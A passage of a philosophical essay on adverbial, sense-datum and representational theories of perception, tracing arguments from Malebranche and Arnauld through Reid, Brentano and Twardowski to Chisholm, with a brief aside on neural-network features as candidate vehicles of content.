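# Adverbial and Representational Accounts of Perception, and What Makes Internal Features About Things

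## Objects, contents and vehicles: what the dispute is about

Philosophers of perception have long asked whether a perceiver is aware of the things around her directly, or only by way of something in her own mind. In the first half of the twentieth century, the best-known theory with an intermediary was the sense-datum theory, which holds that every experience acquaints us with a special object that has the colours and shapes we seem to see. The adverbial theory, which the American philosopher Roderick Chisholm defended in the 1950s, rejects such objects and holds that to experience red is to sense in a certain way, "redly". Most later philosophers who rejected sense-data have preferred to say that an experience has a content, a way it represents things as being, which can be right or wrong.

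Suppose that on Monday a woman looks at a red square painted on a white wall. On Tuesday, in a room with nothing red in it, she hallucinates a red square, and nothing in the experience would let her tell it from Monday's. Real hallucinations, from drugs or illness, are seldom like this, but philosophers need only assume that such a case could occur.

On Monday her experience is of the painted square. On Tuesday there is no square, yet it would be odd to say her experience is about nothing, since hallucinating a red square differs from hallucinating a green cat. Philosophers call what a state is about its "intentional object", and they allow that an intentional object may not exist. Martin (2003), in *Sensible Appearances*, a history of these debates, gives the example of someone who wants Santa Claus to visit. Nobody concludes from this wish that Santa Claus exists. "Object" here has the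 sense it has in "object of attention", not in "physical object", according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Perception* (2005).

The content of her experience is how it represents things to be, which is roughly that there is a red square on the wall ahead. Monday's and Tuesday's experiences may well share that content, even though it is accurate on Monday and inaccurate on Tuesday. The content can also change while the object stays the same, as when the square looks red at noon and brown at dusk.

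The vehicle is whatever does the representing, presumably some pattern of activity in her visual system. Lee (2024), in *A Theory of Sense-Data*, compares it with a picture. The canvas has its own size and coat of paint, which are properties of the vehicle and distinct from the scene it depicts. A vehicle need not have the properties it represents. The word "red" printed in black ink still stands for red, and nothing in the woman's brain has to be red or square.

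Philosophers disagree about whether there is also an inner object of awareness, something that is itself red and square, that is there on both days, and that she is directly aware of. It is easy to mistake vehicles for such objects. Light from the wall forms an image on her retina and nerve cells fire, all of which takes time, and some people have inferred that she really sees a late link in this chain. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Objects of Perception* rightly rejects this inference. Inner processing, however extensive, does not amount to an inner thing that she is aware of. The retinal image is part of the machinery by which she sees, and she does not attend to it as she attends to her face in a mirror. The delay does not support the inference either, because even if a star has ceased to exist by the time its light arrives, she sees the star as it was.

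### Sense-data and the Phenomenal Principle

Sense-datum theorists hold that on both days the woman is directly aware of an actual thing, the sense-datum, which has the redness and squareness she seems to see. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sense Data* (2021) lists eight points on which the classical authors mostly agreed, including that we are acquainted with a sense-datum without judging anything about it, that it has the properties it appears to have, that only one person can be aware of it, and that it is distinct from the act of sensing it. Sense-datum theorists also hold that it exists in the ordinary, concrete sense. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sense-Data* contrasts it with the object of a false belief. If a hungry man wrongly believes that there is an apple in the fridge, the apple exists only as something his belief represents, but if he hallucinates an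 apple, then on the sense-datum theory there really is a red item before his mind.

G. E. Moore introduced the term "sense-datum" at Cambridge in 1909, and Bertrand Russell made it widely known three years later. Neither meant a mental image by it. Russell wrote in 1914 that he regarded sense-data as "not mental" and as part of the subject-matter of physics, and Moore kept returning to the possibility that a visual sense-datum is part of the facing surface of the thing seen. Martin explains that they were realists rebelling against idealism, who took sensing to be a form of knowing and held that what we know must be independent of our knowing it. Sense-data that depend on the mind belong mainly to the second half of the twentieth century, and "inner object" describes those better than it describes Russell's. In all versions, a sense-datum is an existing thing that really has the apparent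 qualities.

Howard Robinson, a later defender of sense-data, named the claim behind this the Phenomenal Principle: if something appears to a person to have a sensible quality, then she is aware of something that does have it. H. H. Price thought this was obvious to anyone who reflects on their own experience. C. D. Broad supported it with the example of a round penny that looks elliptical from the side. If nothing elliptical is before the mind, he argued, it is hard to understand why the penny looks elliptical rather than some other shape.

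Broad's defence is better because it is an argument. But the argument is an inference to the best explanation, so its strength depends on whether anything else explains the look of the penny equally well. Chisholm later accused sense-datum theorists of a "sense-datum fallacy", the step from "this appears elliptical" to "there is an elliptical appearance". That would be a fair charge against anyone who thought the second statement followed logically from the first, but Broad did not think so. He knew of a rival account on which things simply have properties of appearing certain ways, alongside their actual shapes and colours, and he rejected it because he thought it explained too little. The disagreement is therefore about the nature of experience, and it cannot be settled by pointing out that "this appears elliptical" does not entail that anything is elliptical.

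### The argument from illusion

In a slightly different case, the square on the wall is white, and a red lamp makes it look red. Here the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version of the argument from illusion runs as follows.

1. The square on the wall looks red to her, and it is not red.
2. When something looks red to her, she is directly aware of something that is red (the Phenomenal Principle).
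3. So what she is directly aware of is not the square on the wall.
4. The same account must hold of seeing a thing as it is and of seeing it as it is not.
5. So even in good light, when the white square looks white, she is not directly aware of it.
6. If she is not directly aware of ordinary things in such good cases, she never is.
7. So she is never directly aware of ordinary things.

The third line does not follow as the argument stands. French and Walters pointed out in 2018 that the Phenomenal Principle introduces a red thing distinct from the white square, but that she could also be aware of the white square. The argument needs a further premise that awareness of one excludes awareness of the other, and it is unclear what would justify that.

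Price appealed to continuity to support treating the good and bad cases alike. As you walk towards a distant football, what you seem to see changes from a flat disc to a bulging surface, with no break at which one kind of object could have replaced another. J. L. Austin, the Oxford critic of the whole tradition, objected that even if we introduce a special entity to explain one experience, we don't have to introduce it into every experience that resembles the first.

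Russell argued in 1912, without calling anything an illusion, that what we see when we look at a table is not the real table, because as we walk round it, what we see changes shape and the real table does not. This shorter argument also relies on the Phenomenal Principle, because unless each apparent shape belongs to something, only how the table looks has changed.

The main rivals of the sense-datum theory all reject that principle. Adverbialists say that the woman under the lamp senses redly, which does not require anything red to be present. Intentionalists, who explain experience by its content, say that she represents the white square as red. Naive realists, who hold that perceiving is a relation to the ordinary thing itself, can say that in that light the white square really does look the way red things look.

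### The argument from hallucination

Tuesday's experience yields a shorter argument, and a more troublesome one.

1. When she hallucinates, she is not directly aware of any ordinary thing.
2. Seeing and hallucinating, when she cannot tell them apart from within, are experiences of the same fundamental kind (the common-kind claim).
3. So she is not directly aware of any ordinary thing when she sees, either.

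This argument does not use the Phenomenal Principle. Its first premise is close to a definition of hallucination, so the argument depends mainly on the common-kind claim. Her inability to tell the two experiences apart suggests that claim but does not prove it, because things that differ in nature can seem exactly alike. A causal argument also supports the claim. A scientist could in principle put her brain into Monday's state with no square present, and like causes should have like effects. Naive realists reject the common-kind claim. They reply that the square is a constituent of Monday's experience as well as a cause of it, so the same brain state without the square cannot produce the same kind of event.

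Adverbialists and intentionalists accept it, and with it the conclusion, but this does not commit them to sense-data. Barnes, a critic of the theory writing in the 1940s, distinguished its negative conclusion, that we do not perceive physical objects, from its positive one, that we perceive sense-data. Getting from the negative conclusion to the positive one requires a further premise, which Lee makes explicit in a version with three parts: every perceptual experience presents some concrete particular; for any perception there could be a hallucination with the same phenomenal character, meaning that it is just the same to undergo; and experiences with the same phenomenal character are of the same metaphysical kind. If all three are true, something that is not an ordinary thing is present to the woman on Tuesday, and Monday's experience must present something of the same sort.

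| Theory | Phenomenal Principle | Common-kind claim | Does experience always present an existing thing? | Tuesday's experience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sense-datum theory (standard form) | Accepts | Accepts | Yes | Awareness of a red, square sense-datum |
| Adverbialism | Rejects | Accepts | No | Sensing in a certain way |
| Intentionalism | Rejects | Accepts | No | Representing a red square that is not there |
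| Naive realism | Rejects | Usually rejects | In perception, yes; in hallucination, usually no | Different in kind from Monday's; accounts vary |

An intentionalist can accept the negative conclusion and still say that the woman sees the wall directly on Monday. Her experience represents the square without her being aware of some prior item, and the square causes the experience in the normal way. She therefore perceives the square directly, even though her experience, taken by itself, could have occurred without it.

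Lee's own theory does not fit the table. He keeps sense-data and identifies them with neural states as their owner is aware of them from the inside. Their qualities differ in kind from those of tomatoes and walls, and he marks the difference with a star, so that the tomato is red and the sense-datum is red★. He therefore rejects the Phenomenal Principle and replaces it with the principle that someone to whom a thing looks red is aware of something red★. On this view, sense-data are the vehicles by which we perceive, and what we perceive is the tomato. Lee does not need to find anything red inside the skull, but he must say what redness★ is, and here he borrows options from the debate about consciousness without choosing between them. Whether or not the theory is true, it is coherent enough to show that we cannot infer, without a separate argument, that a subject is unaware of an inner state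 just because that state is a vehicle.

### Two meanings of "representational"

In the older usage, a representative theory of perception is a theory of inner objects. In his nineteenth-century Edinburgh lectures, Sir William Hamilton applied the word "representative" to theories on which we immediately perceive something other than the external world. Frank Jackson's 1977 defence of sense-data still had the subtitle *A Representative Theory*. A "representative realist" thinks that we perceive a wall by being aware of a sense-datum that stands in for it.

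In the newer usage, a representational theory of experience, or representationalism, is intentionalism, the view that experiences have contents. The representation is a state the woman is in, and she can be aware of the wall without being aware of that state. The two usages name opposing views on the point in dispute. They are easy to confuse because a sense-datum may also have a content, as it does for Lee, and such a theory is then representational in both senses. To avoid confusion, it is best to call the first view an inner-object theory and the second intentionalism, and to ask of anything described as a representation whether the subject is supposed to be aware of it or to be aware of other things by having it.

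### Structure, character and aboutness

These theories address three questions, and an answer to one seldom settles the others. One question, about structure, is whether having an experience consists in standing in a relation to something that exists. Sense-datum theorists say it always does, naive realists say it does when we perceive, and adverbialists say it does not. Intentionalists mostly agree with adverbialists on this question, because a representation can be of something that is not there.

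A different question is what fixes the phenomenal character of an experience. In Lee's classification, naive realists appeal to the objects perceived, intentionalists appeal to contents, and he himself appeals to vehicles. An adverbialist appeals to the manner of sensing. Philosophers could agree about which experiences have which contents and still disagree about this question. One can hold that character never varies unless content does, and still hold, as Lee allows, that the character consists in the sense-data.

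The question of what makes a state about anything remains. Lee says he takes no stand on why a sense-datum has the content it has. Intentionalists use representation to explain experience, but they still need to explain why a given brain state represents red squares and not, for instance, a certain pattern of light on the retina. Panayot Butchvarov, whose 1980 criticism the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses, thinks adverbialists are worse placed. They might say that sensing redly is an experience of a red thing when a red thing causes it. Butchvarov replied that carbon monoxide in the air may cause a headache without making the sufferer conscious of carbon monoxide. His example shows at least that causation alone is not enough. It is hard to say what must be added, and the question arises as much for beliefs, which may have no phenomenal character, as for experiences.

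It also arises for systems that we need not assume have experiences. In research on artificial neural networks, a feature is an internal unit, direction or pattern of activation that researchers pick out and usually label with a meaning, such as "red" or "square". Activations are the numbers that the network's units compute as it processes an input. A feature is a candidate vehicle because it is a state inside the system that things outside can cause and that can affect what the system does. Many states that represent nothing also fit this description. When researchers label a feature "red", they propose a content for it, but the feature may have a different content or none.

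## Ideas and contents as intermediaries, from Arnauld to Twardowski

Long before Moore introduced the term "sense-datum", philosophers argued about whether a representation is something we are aware of. In the seventeenth century the argument concerned "ideas". Descartes had used this word both for the mind's act of thinking of something and for the thing as it exists in thought. Two of his French followers, Nicolas Malebranche and Antoine Arnauld, disagreed about which of these an idea is. Malebranche held that ideas are objects distinct from any act of the mind, while Arnauld held that an idea is simply the act of perceiving.

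### Malebranche's case for ideas as objects

Malebranche thought that we cannot perceive bodies directly. Schulthess (1986), in *Antoine Arnauld et Thomas Reid, défenseurs des certitudes perceptives communes*, finds three reasons for this view in *The Search after Truth*, Malebranche's main work of the 1670s. The first is distance. The soul does not travel to the sun to see it, so it must know the sun through something present to it. The second is that bodies are extended in space and the soul is not, which Malebranche thought left them too little in common for the soul to grasp a body without an intermediary. The third is hallucination. A dreamer sees something when no such body is there, and what he sees has properties. Nothingness has no properties, so what he sees must be real, and Malebranche called it an idea.

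This last argument relies on a maxim quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Malebranche's Theory of Ideas and Vision in God*: "To see nothing is not to see". The maxim could mean that every experience of seeing is of something, which is plausible even for hallucinations, or that every such experience is of something that exists. Malebranche needs the second meaning, but hallucination looks like a counterexample to it. To extend his conclusion to ordinary seeing, he also needs the principle that the immediate objects of perception are all of one kind. This principle resembles the common-kind claim, but it concerns what we are aware of rather than the nature of the experience.

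Malebranche then asked where ideas are. Descartes had taken them to be modifications, or states, of the human mind. Malebranche objected that such states come and go and belong to one person, whereas ideas are unchanging and common to everyone. For example, nobody can find two unequal diameters in a circle, however hard they try. He concluded that ideas are in God, and that in perceiving the world we "see all things in God". Apart from its theology, the argument rests on the sound observation that when two people think about the circle, there are two episodes of thinking, yet in some sense they think the same thing. It does not follow that there is one object that they both inspect.

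Malebranche held that ideas in God are purely geometrical, so they cannot account for the colour of a red square on a wall. He said that when we see the square, we have an idea of its shape, which is in God, and a sensation of red, which is a modification of our own soul and represents nothing. The soul projects the sensation onto the shape, which he compared to painting on a canvas. Several commentators, including Steven Nadler and Nicholas Jolley, have read this as an early adverbialism about colour, on which the soul perceives the square redly and the sensation is not a further object of perception. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that more recent scholars doubt this reading. One reason for doubt is Malebranche's talk of projection, since a manner of perceiving does not seem to be something that could be spread over a shape.

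### Arnauld's reply

In *On True and False Ideas* (1683), Arnauld replied that Malebranche's argument from distance confused nearness in space with "objective" presence, which at the time meant presence as an object of thought. Perception requires objective presence, he argued, and nearness does not supply it. A soul beside the sun would not perceive it merely by being near, and Malebranche himself held that the soul needs an idea even to know its own body. Arnauld concluded that distance does not prevent an object from being present to the mind in this sense.

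Arnauld also quickly dismissed the argument that body and soul have too little in common. Knowing a stone does not change the stone or require it to become spiritual first. He held that God wanted our souls to be able to know bodies, and, as Schulthess shows, he drew on the medieval doctrine that whatever exists can be known. The appeal to God's will won't persuade everyone, but Malebranche had claimed that direct knowledge of bodies was impossible, so Arnauld could fairly ask him to show why a difference in nature should rule it out.

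Arnauld granted that we can have a perception when nothing outside the mind corresponds to it, as in hallucination. In that case, he said, we perceive or conceive a merely possible object, and the act of perceiving does everything Malebranche wanted a separate idea to do. The separate idea should therefore be dropped, because we should not multiply entities without necessity.

Arnauld kept the word "idea". He held that a single modification of the mind stands in two relations. We call it a "perception" when considering its relation to the mind it modifies, and an "idea" when considering its relation to the thing perceived. He could therefore accept that we know things only by means of ideas. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Antoine Arnauld* quotes him as denying only that there is "any intermediary between our perceptions and the object". The *Logic* that he wrote with Pierre Nicole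 says that we know what is outside us only through the mediation of ideas within us. Ian Hacking took this to mean that the mind contemplates its ideas and wonders what lies beyond them. On Arnauld's account of ideas, it can equally mean that we know things by perceiving them.

Scholars still disagree about whether this theory makes ideas objects in the mind. According to *Arnauld's Theory of Perception*, ideas are acts and Arnauld is a direct realist, someone who thinks that we perceive external things without first perceiving anything else. *Arnauld's Verbal Distinction between Ideas and Perceptions* (2016) argues that ideas are objects in the mind, and that Arnauld denied only that these objects are really distinct from the external ones. The disagreement arises from his doctrine that the thing perceived has "objective being" in the perception. If the sun exists objectively in my mind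 when I think of it, this could mean either that I am thinking of the sun or that something in my mind is the sun as I think of it. Arnauld plainly meant the first, but it is harder to say whether his doctrine lets him avoid the second, particularly when the object is merely possible and there is no external thing for the mental one to be identical with.

Arnauld partly anticipates adverbialism. Like the adverbialists, he rejects inner objects and takes an experience to be a modification of the person's mind. But he also thinks that every perception by its nature has an object and represents that object as having certain properties, which is closer to intentionalism. He differs from the adverbialists about sensations too. He takes the idea of pain to be a clear perception of a state of one's own mind, and thinks the idea becomes confused when we judge that the pain is in the hand. An adverbialist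 would say that to be in pain is to sense in a certain manner, and would see no need for a perception directed at that state.

### Reid on ideas and sensations

Thomas Reid, a Scottish philosopher, took up the attack on ideas in the second half of the eighteenth century, with David Hume as his main opponent. He found the theory of ideas most clearly in John Locke, who had written that the mind knows things only by the intervention of the ideas it has of them. Reid accepted the word "idea" as a name for the act of conceiving something but objected, as Schulthess explains, to a further thing between the act and its object. He traced the belief in such a thing to the assumption that the mind can deal only with what is present in it or in the brain.

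In his *Essays on the Intellectual Powers of Man* (1785), Reid complained that philosophers had assumed ideas exist without giving evidence for them, and that ideas explain nothing. If we do not understand how the mind perceives a distant tree, we understand no better how it perceives a nearby image of the tree. This is a good objection to anyone who introduces ideas only to explain how we perceive things at a distance. It has less force against the argument from hallucination, where there is no tree to perceive.

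Reid also considered Hume's argument that what we see when we look at a table must be an image, because it seems to get smaller as we walk away while the real table stays the same size. Reid distinguished the table's real size, which we measure in feet, from its apparent size, which depends on the angle it takes up at the eye. By geometry, the apparent size of an unchanging table must shrink as we move away from it, so the change is what we should expect if we are seeing the real table. Russell later made a similar argument from changes in the table's apparent shape, which can be answered in the same way.

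Reid's alternative to ideas depends on a distinction between sensation and perception. When someone smells a rose, she has a sensation, which exists only while she feels it, and she perceives a quality of the rose, which the rose has even when nobody is near. A sensation has no object beyond itself. In his *Inquiry into the Human Mind* (1764), Reid held that feeling a pain signifies no more than being pained, although the grammar of "I feel a pain", like that of "I see a tree", suggests an act directed at a thing. Perception does have an object. It consists of a conception of some external thing and an irresistible belief that the thing now exists. We do not reach this belief by reasoning; our sensations prompt it, as signs, without resembling anything in the external thing. The feeling we get when we press a table is nothing like the table's hardness, which is the firm cohesion of its parts,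 and we normally pay the feeling no attention.

*Adverbialist accounts of perceptual experience*, a 2002 book chapter, counts Reid and Chisholm among the philosophers who reject an act-object analysis of experience. The description fits Reid's account of sensation well, better than it fits Arnauld. His account of perception has a different structure, because conceiving of a rose is an act directed at a rose. He applied the same structure to things that do not exist, writing that someone who conceives a centaur conceives an animal, not an image of one, though one could conceive an image too. On this view, the fact that there are no centaurs does not imply that we conceive a mental substitute for one. Reid did not explain how an act can be directed at a centaur when there are none, but treated this as a basic power of the mind.

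### The veil of perception

Arnauld's last objection to Malebranche was that Malebranche introduced ideas to explain how we see bodies, but ended by denying that we see them. In the words of the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Arnauld thought that the theory "actually demonstrates that we never perceive such bodies". Later philosophers speak of a veil of perception, and part of the worry is about knowledge. If we are only ever aware of ideas, we cannot compare them with bodies, and it is unclear how we could find out that any bodies exist. The worry can also be about thought, since it is unclear how people who had only ever been aware of ideas could even think about bodies.

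Malebranche conceded that sensations give us only a strong inclination to believe in bodies. He held that this inclination is enough for avoiding danger, but that only faith makes the belief certain. Arnauld thought reason could make it certain. He argued that he could make himself understood through language, and that if there were no external world, God would be deceiving him whenever he took himself to be talking to someone. This argument will convince only those who already accept Descartes' proof of a God who does not deceive.

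Defenders of ideas can give a better reply to the worry about thought by comparing ideas with words. A woman who says that Vienna lies on the Danube uses the word "Vienna" to talk about the city. The word does not hide the city from her or replace it as her topic, and without the word or a substitute she could not say anything about Vienna at all. Perhaps a mind likewise uses ideas to think about things.

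The comparison with words shows that using an intermediary does not by itself change what we are talking or thinking about, but it does not show how ideas come to stand for anything. "Vienna" stands for Vienna because people have lived there, visited it or seen it on maps, and have settled on that name. On Malebranche's theory, people have dealings with bodies only through ideas, and nobody decides what an idea stands for. He held that ideas are the models from which God made bodies, and so represent them by their own nature. A defender of ideas who does not appeal to God needs another explanation. The comparison also does nothing to resolve the worry about knowledge, because people can talk about cities that do not exist. It favours Arnauld's conception of ideas over Malebranche's, because speakers normally attend to what they are talking about and hardly notice their words, whereas Malebranche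 thought the mind attends first to ideas.

### Brentano on intentional inexistence

In *Psychology from an Empirical Standpoint* (1874), Franz Brentano held that every mental phenomenon "includes something as object within itself". To love is to love something, and to judge is to affirm or deny something. He called this feature "the intentional (or mental) inexistence of an object", a phrase he took from the scholastics. He used it to distinguish mental phenomena from physical ones, claiming that no physical phenomenon has anything like it.

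The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intentionality* describes two ways of reading Brentano's phrase "intentional inexistence". He may have meant that the object exists in the mind, that the mind can be directed at objects that do not exist, or both. The second reading requires no inner object. The wording favours the first, because "inexistence" comes from the Latin for being in something, and Brentano also speaks of "immanent objectivity" and of containing an object. His examples of physical phenomena also support the first reading, because they include colours and chords as they appear to the person who sees or hears them. On this reading, Brentano is closer to Malebranche than to Reid, except that he puts the object in our minds rather than in God's.

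By 1905 Brentano was denying that he had ever meant the first. He wrote to his former student Anton Marty that when we think of a horse, the object of our thought is a horse, not a "thought-of horse". This is close to what Reid had said about the centaur. Readers have since disagreed about whether the letter accurately reports what Brentano believed in 1874.

Brentano's later position is clear. In an appendix he added in 1911, he compared thinking of something with ordinary relations. If one thing is larger than another, or causes it, both exist. But if someone thinks of something, only the thinker has to exist. When I correctly deny that there are centaurs, I exclude the existence of the very things I am thinking of. Brentano therefore suspected that thinking of something is not a relation at all, and he proposed to call it "quasi-relational". By then he also held that we can think only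 of concrete things, so he no longer accepted special entities whose whole being consists in someone's thinking of them.

This removes the inner object, but it makes the question of how thoughts about different things differ more pressing. One person is thinking of a mermaid and another of a unicorn. There are no mermaids or unicorns, and if there are no inner objects either, then all that exists in each case is a person thinking. Yet something about the two people must be different.

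### Twardowski's distinction between content and object

Brentano's 1874 passage used "reference to a content" and "direction toward an object" as if they meant the same thing. Kasimir Twardowski, another of his students, distinguished them. He knew the older dispute about ideas, and his 1892 study of Descartes, *Idée et perception*, credited Arnauld with defining a perception as an act of presenting something and an idea as the content presented. But Arnauld had said that perception and idea are one modification under two names, and he was arguing against something very close to a content distinct from the act.

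Two years later, in *On the Content and Object of Presentations*, Twardowski argued for the distinction himself. In Brentano's school, a presentation is the simplest kind of mental state, in which a person has something in mind without yet accepting or rejecting it. Twardowski held that each presentation involves an act, a content and an object. The content is part of the mental event and exists whenever the event does. The object is what the person is thinking of, and it need not exist.

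Twardowski first had to answer the Bohemian philosopher Bernard Bolzano, who had claimed in 1837 that some presentations have no object, such as those of a golden mountain or a round square. Twardowski replied that Bolzano had mistaken an object that does not exist for the lack of an object. Someone who says that there are no round squares is denying that something exists. She cannot be denying the existence of her presentation's content, because that content exists while she is thinking. The content also cannot be both round and square, because nothing that exists is both. So the content and the object are distinct. The golden mountain shows this more simply, because it would be very large and made of gold, and no part of anyone's mind is.

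His other main argument concerns presentations that differ but have the same object. We can think of Salzburg as the birthplace of Mozart or as the city on the site of the Roman town of Juvavum. Both presentations are of the same city, so they must differ in their contents. Gottlob Frege had made a similar point in 1892 about the names "Hesperus" and "Phosphorus". Both names stand for Venus, but a rational person can accept that Hesperus is shining without accepting that Phosphorus is.

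Twardowski's version of the argument from the round square requires accepting that there are objects that have properties but do not exist. Most analytic philosophers have refused to accept this, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. But the useful part of the argument doesn't depend on it. When someone thinks of a golden mountain, something is going on in her mind and there is no golden mountain, so whatever is going on in her mind is not a golden mountain.

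It is less clear that any of this establishes a content over and above the act. The difference between the two thoughts about Salzburg is not in Salzburg, but they might simply be different acts, as a waltz and a march are different ways of moving and do not contain different objects. Laird Addis, in the opening chapter of Forrai and Kampis's *Intentionality* (2005), thinks that Twardowski was probably the first to argue explicitly for mental content, but that his arguments are not good. Addis offers another. Two people, one thinking about a mermaid and the other about a unicorn, will give different answers when asked what they are thinking about. Mermaids and unicorns cannot cause the difference, because they do not exist, so its immediate cause must be some property that one person has in herself and the other lacks. Addis allows that this argument shows only that some such property goes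 with each object of thought, and not yet that the property is a sign of that object. An adverbialist could accept the argument and say that the property is a way of thinking.

Twardowski used painting to explain what he meant by a content. A painter who paints a landscape also paints a picture. The phrase "painted landscape" can refer to the picture, which is paint on canvas and not a landscape, or to an actual valley she painted. Similarly, he thought, "presented object" can refer to the content, which we present *in* the presentation, or to the object, which we present *through* it.

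These two prepositions suggest different theories. If we present a content to ourselves, as we look at a picture to see what a valley is like, then the mind is aware of the content, and the worry about the veil returns. If we only think of Salzburg through the content, we do not have to be aware of the content first, though we may still be able to notice it. Arnauld had said that every perception is also a consciousness of itself, without making the perception its own main object.

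Twardowski's word "content" also covers both the vehicle, which belongs to one person's mind, and the content proper. Edmund Husserl, another student of Brentano's, objected that these cannot be the same, because two people can both think of Salzburg as the birthplace of Mozart even though no part of one person's mind is part of the other's. Malebranche had noticed something similar about the circle and inferred that both minds must perceive a shared object. Someone who takes contents to be the means by which we think of things can say instead that the two thoughts present the city in the same way.

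## Chisholm's adverbial account of perception

Roderick Chisholm gave adverbialism its best-known form, but his teacher C. J. Ducasse had already proposed treating a colour as a way of sensing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Roderick Chisholm* records that Chisholm studied with Ducasse as an undergraduate at Brown University, and that Moore and Russell both visited Harvard while he was a doctoral student there. In 1942, the year Chisholm received his doctorate, Ducasse published a reply to an argument Moore had made almost forty years earlier.

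### Moore's blue and Ducasse's waltz

Six years before he introduced the term "sense-datum", Moore attacked the idealist claim that to exist is to be perceived in "The Refutation of Idealism" (1903). He argued that the sensations of blue and green are both states of awareness, but differ in what they are awareness of. He thought that a person who attends carefully enough can distinguish the awareness from the blue. He concluded that the two are distinct, so blue could exist without anyone being aware of it.

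Ducasse's reply appeared in Schilpp's *The Philosophy of G. E. Moore* (1942), a collection of essays on Moore with Moore's answers. It begins by noting that we use the same verb when we say that someone tastes quinine and that she tastes a bitter taste. The quinine was there before she tasted it, but the bitter taste exists only in the tasting. Similarly, a waltz exists only while somebody dances it. "Waltz" names a kind of dancing, and to dance a waltz is to dance in a certain manner, or "waltzily", as Ducasse put it. He proposed that blue stands to sensing as the waltz stands to dancing, so that to sense blue is to sense "bluely".

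If this is right, Moore's appeal to careful attention proves little. Someone who glimpses a ballroom through a closing door may notice that people are dancing without noticing which dance it is. She has distinguished dancing from waltzing, but it does not follow that there could be a waltz with no dancing. Perhaps we distinguish awareness from blue in the same way, by noticing the general activity and ignoring its specific form. Ducasse said that to show the two can exist apart, we would need the sort of evidence we have about greenness and sweetness, where some green apples are not sweet and some sweet apples are not green. But nobody can observe blue without awareness, because observing it means being aware of it.

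Ducasse counted our inability to observe unperceived blue as circumstantial evidence for his own view. It is hardly evidence, since we couldn't observe unperceived blue even if it existed. But he did show that Moore had left a possibility open.

Moore had considered whether the awareness of blue might itself be blue, but thought the question unimportant because the awareness would still be *of* blue. Ducasse replied that the word "blue" is ambiguous. Lapis lazuli is blue because it makes people who look at it in daylight sense bluely, whereas "blue" applied to an awareness names the kind of awareness it is.

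Broad had observed that a sensation of red seems to involve both an act of sensing and a red object, but a headache does not so obviously involve an act of sensing and a "headachy" object. This seems to favour Ducasse, because if Moore were right about sensations in general, the two should seem alike. Reid had made much the same point about pain. Ducasse still had to explain why red seems different. He suggested that it is because we turn and focus our eyes, so seeing red comes with sensations from the eye muscles. This may explain why seeing feels like an activity, but it does not explain why the red seems to be over there on the wall.

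### The speckled hen

Chisholm's first contribution, also in 1942, concerned a puzzle that Gilbert Ryle had put to A. J. Ayer, who was then defending sense-data. Someone glances at a hen with 48 speckles on the side facing her. If she is aware of a sense-datum with 48 speckles, and cannot be mistaken about her sense-data, she should be able to say that there are 48, but she cannot. Ayer replied that the sense-datum has many speckles but no definite number of them.

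The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Roderick M. Chisholm* describes Chisholm's objection to this as a dilemma. Ayer might mean that "the sense-datum has 48 speckles" is neither true nor false, but then he must give up the logical law that every statement is one or the other. Or he might mean that the sense-datum has many speckles but no particular number of them. Chisholm compared this second option to predicting that someone would win the war in 1943, but not in any month of that year.

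A sense-datum theorist could instead say that the sense-datum has 48 speckles without the woman knowing it. This is coherent, but it gives up the idea that we cannot be wrong about sense-data, which was one of the main reasons for basing knowledge on them.

Chisholm concluded only that some statements about one's own experience need no evidence beyond the experience, while others do. The woman needs no further evidence that she seems to see red speckles, but she would have to count to know that she seems to see 48. Most people can recognise five speckles, or the three sides of a triangle, without counting, but everyone would have to count the sides of a thousand-sided figure. People differ in what they can recognise without counting, and a small child may have trouble recognising even a triangle. This conclusion is about knowledge and leaves open what the woman is aware of before she counts.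 Chisholm's answer to that question came out of his work on the word "appears".

### Three uses of "appears"

Broad had rejected the rival theory on which ordinary things simply appear to us in various ways. According to *Moore's Dilemma* (2014), Moore said in 1918 that he could not rule this theory out, and rejected it only in 1953. Chisholm took it up in his 1950 paper "The Theory of Appearing". Whether the theory is a real alternative depends on what "appears" means, and Chisholm distinguished three uses of the word.

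In its epistemic use, "appears" reports what the speaker is inclined to believe. Chisholm's example in *The Myth of the Given* (1964) is "General de Gaulle seems to have been successful". The speaker is hedging and is not describing any sensory experience.

In its comparative use, "the wall appears white" means that the wall appears the way white things normally appear. This describes an experience by relating it to other things and other occasions.

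In its noncomparative use, the same sentence describes the present way of appearing without comparing it to anything. Chisholm thought we need this use to make sense of the remark that white things normally appear white. On the comparative reading, the remark means that white things normally appear the way white things normally appear, which is trivial. But we can use it to say something that might have been false. If all white things began to look the way blue things look now, and continued to, they would no longer normally appear white.

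When a woman knows that a red lamp is shining on a white square, the square appears red to her in the comparative and noncomparative senses but not in the epistemic sense, because she is not inclined to believe that it is red. Alston (1999), in *Back to the Theory of Appearing*, adds that something may look like a mango to a person who has no concept of a mango, because it can still look to her the way mangoes normally look.

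Chisholm needed the noncomparative use for his theory of knowledge. He held that when we ask what justifies a belief, and then what justifies that, we eventually reach statements whose only justification is that they are true. If someone asks what justifies me in thinking that I believe Socrates is mortal, I can only reply that I do believe it. Chisholm thought that some statements about how things appear are also justified in this way. A comparative statement that something looks white cannot be, because it includes a claim about how white things have looked at other times, and we can ask for evidence for that claim.

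### From "appears red" to "is appeared to redly"

We can easily commit what Chisholm called the sense-datum fallacy without noticing. When we reword "the square appears red to the woman" as "the square presents a red appearance to her", the adjective "red" shifts from describing how the square appears to describing a new thing, the appearance.

The step is not valid in general. A coat may look expensive, but its look does not cost a lot of money. A sense-datum theorist will reply that the Phenomenal Principle covers only sensible qualities such as colour and shape, and that price is not one. That is fair, but she then needs a reason to treat colour and shape as special, since the form of the sentence does not provide one. Martin observes that Moore, Russell, Broad and Price all assumed, with hardly any comment, that whenever someone has a sensory experience there is actually something that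 she senses. Chisholm's charge is stronger against that assumption than against Broad's inference to the best explanation.

Chisholm did not stop at "the square appears red to her", as the theory of appearing does, because that wording does not cover hallucination. The verb "appear" needs a subject, and when the woman hallucinates a red square, nothing on the wall can be its subject. The noun "appearance" applies to dreams and hallucinations as well, but it misleadingly suggests a thing. Chisholm wanted an equally general expression without that suggestion, so he rephrased the verb to make the person its subject.

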